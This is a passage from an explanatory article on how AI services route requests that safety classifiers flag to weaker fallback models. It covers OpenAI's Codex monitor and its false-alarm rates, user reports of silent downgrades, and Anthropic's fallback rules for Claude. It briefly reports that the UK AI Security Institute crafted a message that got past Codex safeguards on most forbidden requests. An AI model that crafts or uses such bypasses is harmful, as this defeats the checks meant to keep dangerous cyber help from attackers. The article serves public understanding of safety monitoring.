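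Of the three changes, only the lower default altered the choice of method. The deletion bug is still relevant because its symptoms could easily be mistaken for those of a weaker model or less reasoning. It passed code reviews by people and machines, as well as automated tests. Two unrelated experiments then obscured it, and Anthropic's engineers needed more than a week to find the cause.

### Switching models for safety

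Some services also use classifiers to detect signs of a dangerous request and send such requests to a less capable model, regardless of how hard the task is. This roughly resembles the Simplex architecture, although nobody has proved the fallback model safe.

OpenAI used this method in February 2026 for Codex, its programming agent. The newest model, GPT-5.3-Codex, had passed the company's thresholds on all three tests of hacking ability, so OpenAI could not rule out that the model could automate serious attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier decides whether a text concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model places it in a category, from low-risk legitimate work to plainly harmful action. Some of the high-risk traffic then goes to an older model, GPT-5.2.

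The argument for switching models is that users' intentions are hard to judge from their requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from a programmer repairing a product or from someone planning to break into it. Answering with a weaker model is a compromise between refusing, which would leave the honest programmer without help, and giving a full answer from the strongest model, which might help an attacker.

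The fallback's value as a compromise depends on what the weaker model can do. OpenAI ran 11 simulated network attacks with both GPT-5.3-Codex and the reasoning version of GPT-5.2. GPT-5.3-Codex completed ten and GPT-5.2 completed seven, so the fallback reduces the help available to an attacker but leaves much of it. The two models scored about the same on a test of ordinary programming work inside OpenAI. By these results, a legitimate user who is switched to GPT-5.2 loses little on everyday code and more on security work.

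The monitor often flags requests that aren't dangerous. On a deliberately hard set of examples, it caught 77.8% of the dangerous prompts, but only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged were dangerous. For the model's answers, the figures were 88.8% and 24.1%. OpenAI chose to catch as many dangerous cases as possible and accepted that the system would sometimes obstruct low-risk work.

These percentages don't apply to ordinary traffic, where dangerous requests are presumably much rarer. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are dangerous, and a monitor catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 80 dangerous requests and 999 harmless ones, so about 93% of its flags would be wrong. Even if rerouting affects only a very small portion of traffic, as OpenAI expected, most of the rerouted requests could therefore be harmless.

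The protection is also incomplete. The UK government's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to write a message that got past the safeguards. The message worked on 78% of a set of forbidden requests within 200 attempts at each.

### Programmers wrongly flagged in February 2026

Complaints from Codex users began within days. In *Ask HN* (2026), a discussion on the programmers' site Hacker News, a subscriber wrote that Codex had suddenly become slower and felt different. The subscriber turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 had answered a request on 12 February, with no notice in the program. The subscriber later reported that the switching had returned even after an identity check. Some of the flags that month reportedly came from a bug that OpenAI then fixed.

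OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* acknowledges that the system may flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. At first, only a test version of the Codex command-line program showed a notice when the model changed, and OpenAI promised notices in its other programs within days. Until then, users had to check the logs to find out which model had answered.

Repeated flags could also affect the whole account. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, describes a stage at which every request goes to the weaker model until the user joins the Trusted Access programme or the restriction expires. Even a request to change the colour of a button then goes to the weaker model. OpenAI said it planned to judge requests individually in most cases. Vaughan also points to dozens of reports of false alarms on the project's public page. These show that false alarms happened, but their rate can't be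 calculated without the total number of users.

### How Claude handles a flagged request

Anthropic switches models more openly. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* sets out the rules for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Classifiers check every request and everything else the model reads, including files, web pages and stored memories, so text that the user didn't write can trigger a switch. The fallback depends on the subject:

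| Subject of the flagged request | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology that could help cause harm | No switch | Opus 5 answers |
| Some work on building leading language models | No switch | Opus 5 answers |
| Attempts to copy out the model's reasoning | Blocked | Blocked |

The user sees a notice of the switch and a label on the answer naming the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays with the weaker model, though the user can switch back at any time. Anthropic advises editing the flagged request first, because it is still in the conversation and may trigger the classifiers again. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and the user decides whether to rewrite it or send it to a weaker model.

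False alarms can cost customers money as well as reduce quality. When a classifier stops a request before any output, Anthropic still charges for it in every category except cybersecurity. Anthropic says false alarms are rarest in the three categories it charges for, but it publishes no false-alarm rates, so outsiders can't check that claim or compare its classifiers with OpenAI's.

Developers who build their own products on Claude have to set up the fallback themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns the code that normally signals success and a reason for stopping. A program that checked only the code could treat the blocked request as a finished answer.

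By mid-2026 OpenAI had changed its approach for some GPT-5.6 models. Codex now runs an extra check on a flagged request, tells the user that this takes time, and then shows the answer or withholds it. While waiting, the user can retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model. OpenAI states that Codex "will not silently switch models through this control". If the check clears a wrongly flagged request, the user can now get a delayed answer instead of a weaker one. Many flags can still affect the whole account, because the checks can then run temporarily on every request, whatever its subject.

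### ChatGPT requests answered by a smaller model

The promise covers only that control, and another silent switch followed in ChatGPT a few weeks later. In *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user posted a record from 23 August 2026. The user had requested GPT-5.6 with extended reasoning, but the server's record listed GPT-5.5-mini as the model that answered, and no notice had appeared. In another thread, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* (2026), a user reported that such answers were still labeled GPT-5.6 Sol. If so, the feature that OpenAI had introduced to show the router's choices was displaying the wrong model.

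According to *August 26 Update*, a subscriber's forum post, OpenAI said it had fixed a bug that moved about 3% of Pro and Thinking turns to GPT-5.5-mini. The post also lists about 20 other problems, from missing files to answers that never arrived, but the subscriber was careful not to blame them all on routing.

The switch to a smaller model may also have been deliberate. An OpenAI employee replied in one of the threads that the company may temporarily limit access to some models because of activity on an account, even a paid one, but declined to give details of the checks. One user spent four days on the smaller model before a banner warned that somebody else might be using the account. The user denied sharing it and called the warning a false alarm. An accidental switch and a deliberate restriction looked the same from the outside, but a user can only wait for a bug to be fixed, whereas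 securing the account may get a restriction lifted.

### Why wrong choices last and are hard to trace

In several of these cases, one wrong decision affected many later answers. Claude's sticky routing kept a conversation on the wrong server, a safety flag can leave the rest of a conversation with a weaker model, and repeated flags in Codex changed the model for an entire account. Keeping the same choice avoids the harm that rapid switching can do. It also saves computation, because servers store the text they have already processed, and moving a conversation means processing it again. Anthropic gives users a credit for the cost of this reprocessing when a safety switch causes it. But an error lasts as long as the choice does, unless the system rechecks whether the choice still suits the conversation.

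Naming the model on each answer only partly solves the problem of silent changes. It would have helped the Codex users in February, but it would not have helped in August and September 2025, when the right model was running on the wrong servers, or in March 2026, when the right model was reasoning less. A complete record would also include the server configuration, the level of effort and any material the system had removed from the conversation.

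Such records would make routing faults much easier to find than tests of average quality do. In the example of the wrong servers, overall accuracy dropped by 0.16 points, too little for any ordinary test to detect. If engineers scored only the misrouted requests, they would see accuracy of 60% instead of 80%, a difference that a sample of 100 would usually reveal. When the fault is a mismatch between the model a user asked for and the one that answered, they can count the mismatches without scoring any answers. Counting mismatches can't catch a working router that classifies a hard question as easy, because the intended model is the one that answers. That error shows up only if someone runs the same question on another model in the pool.
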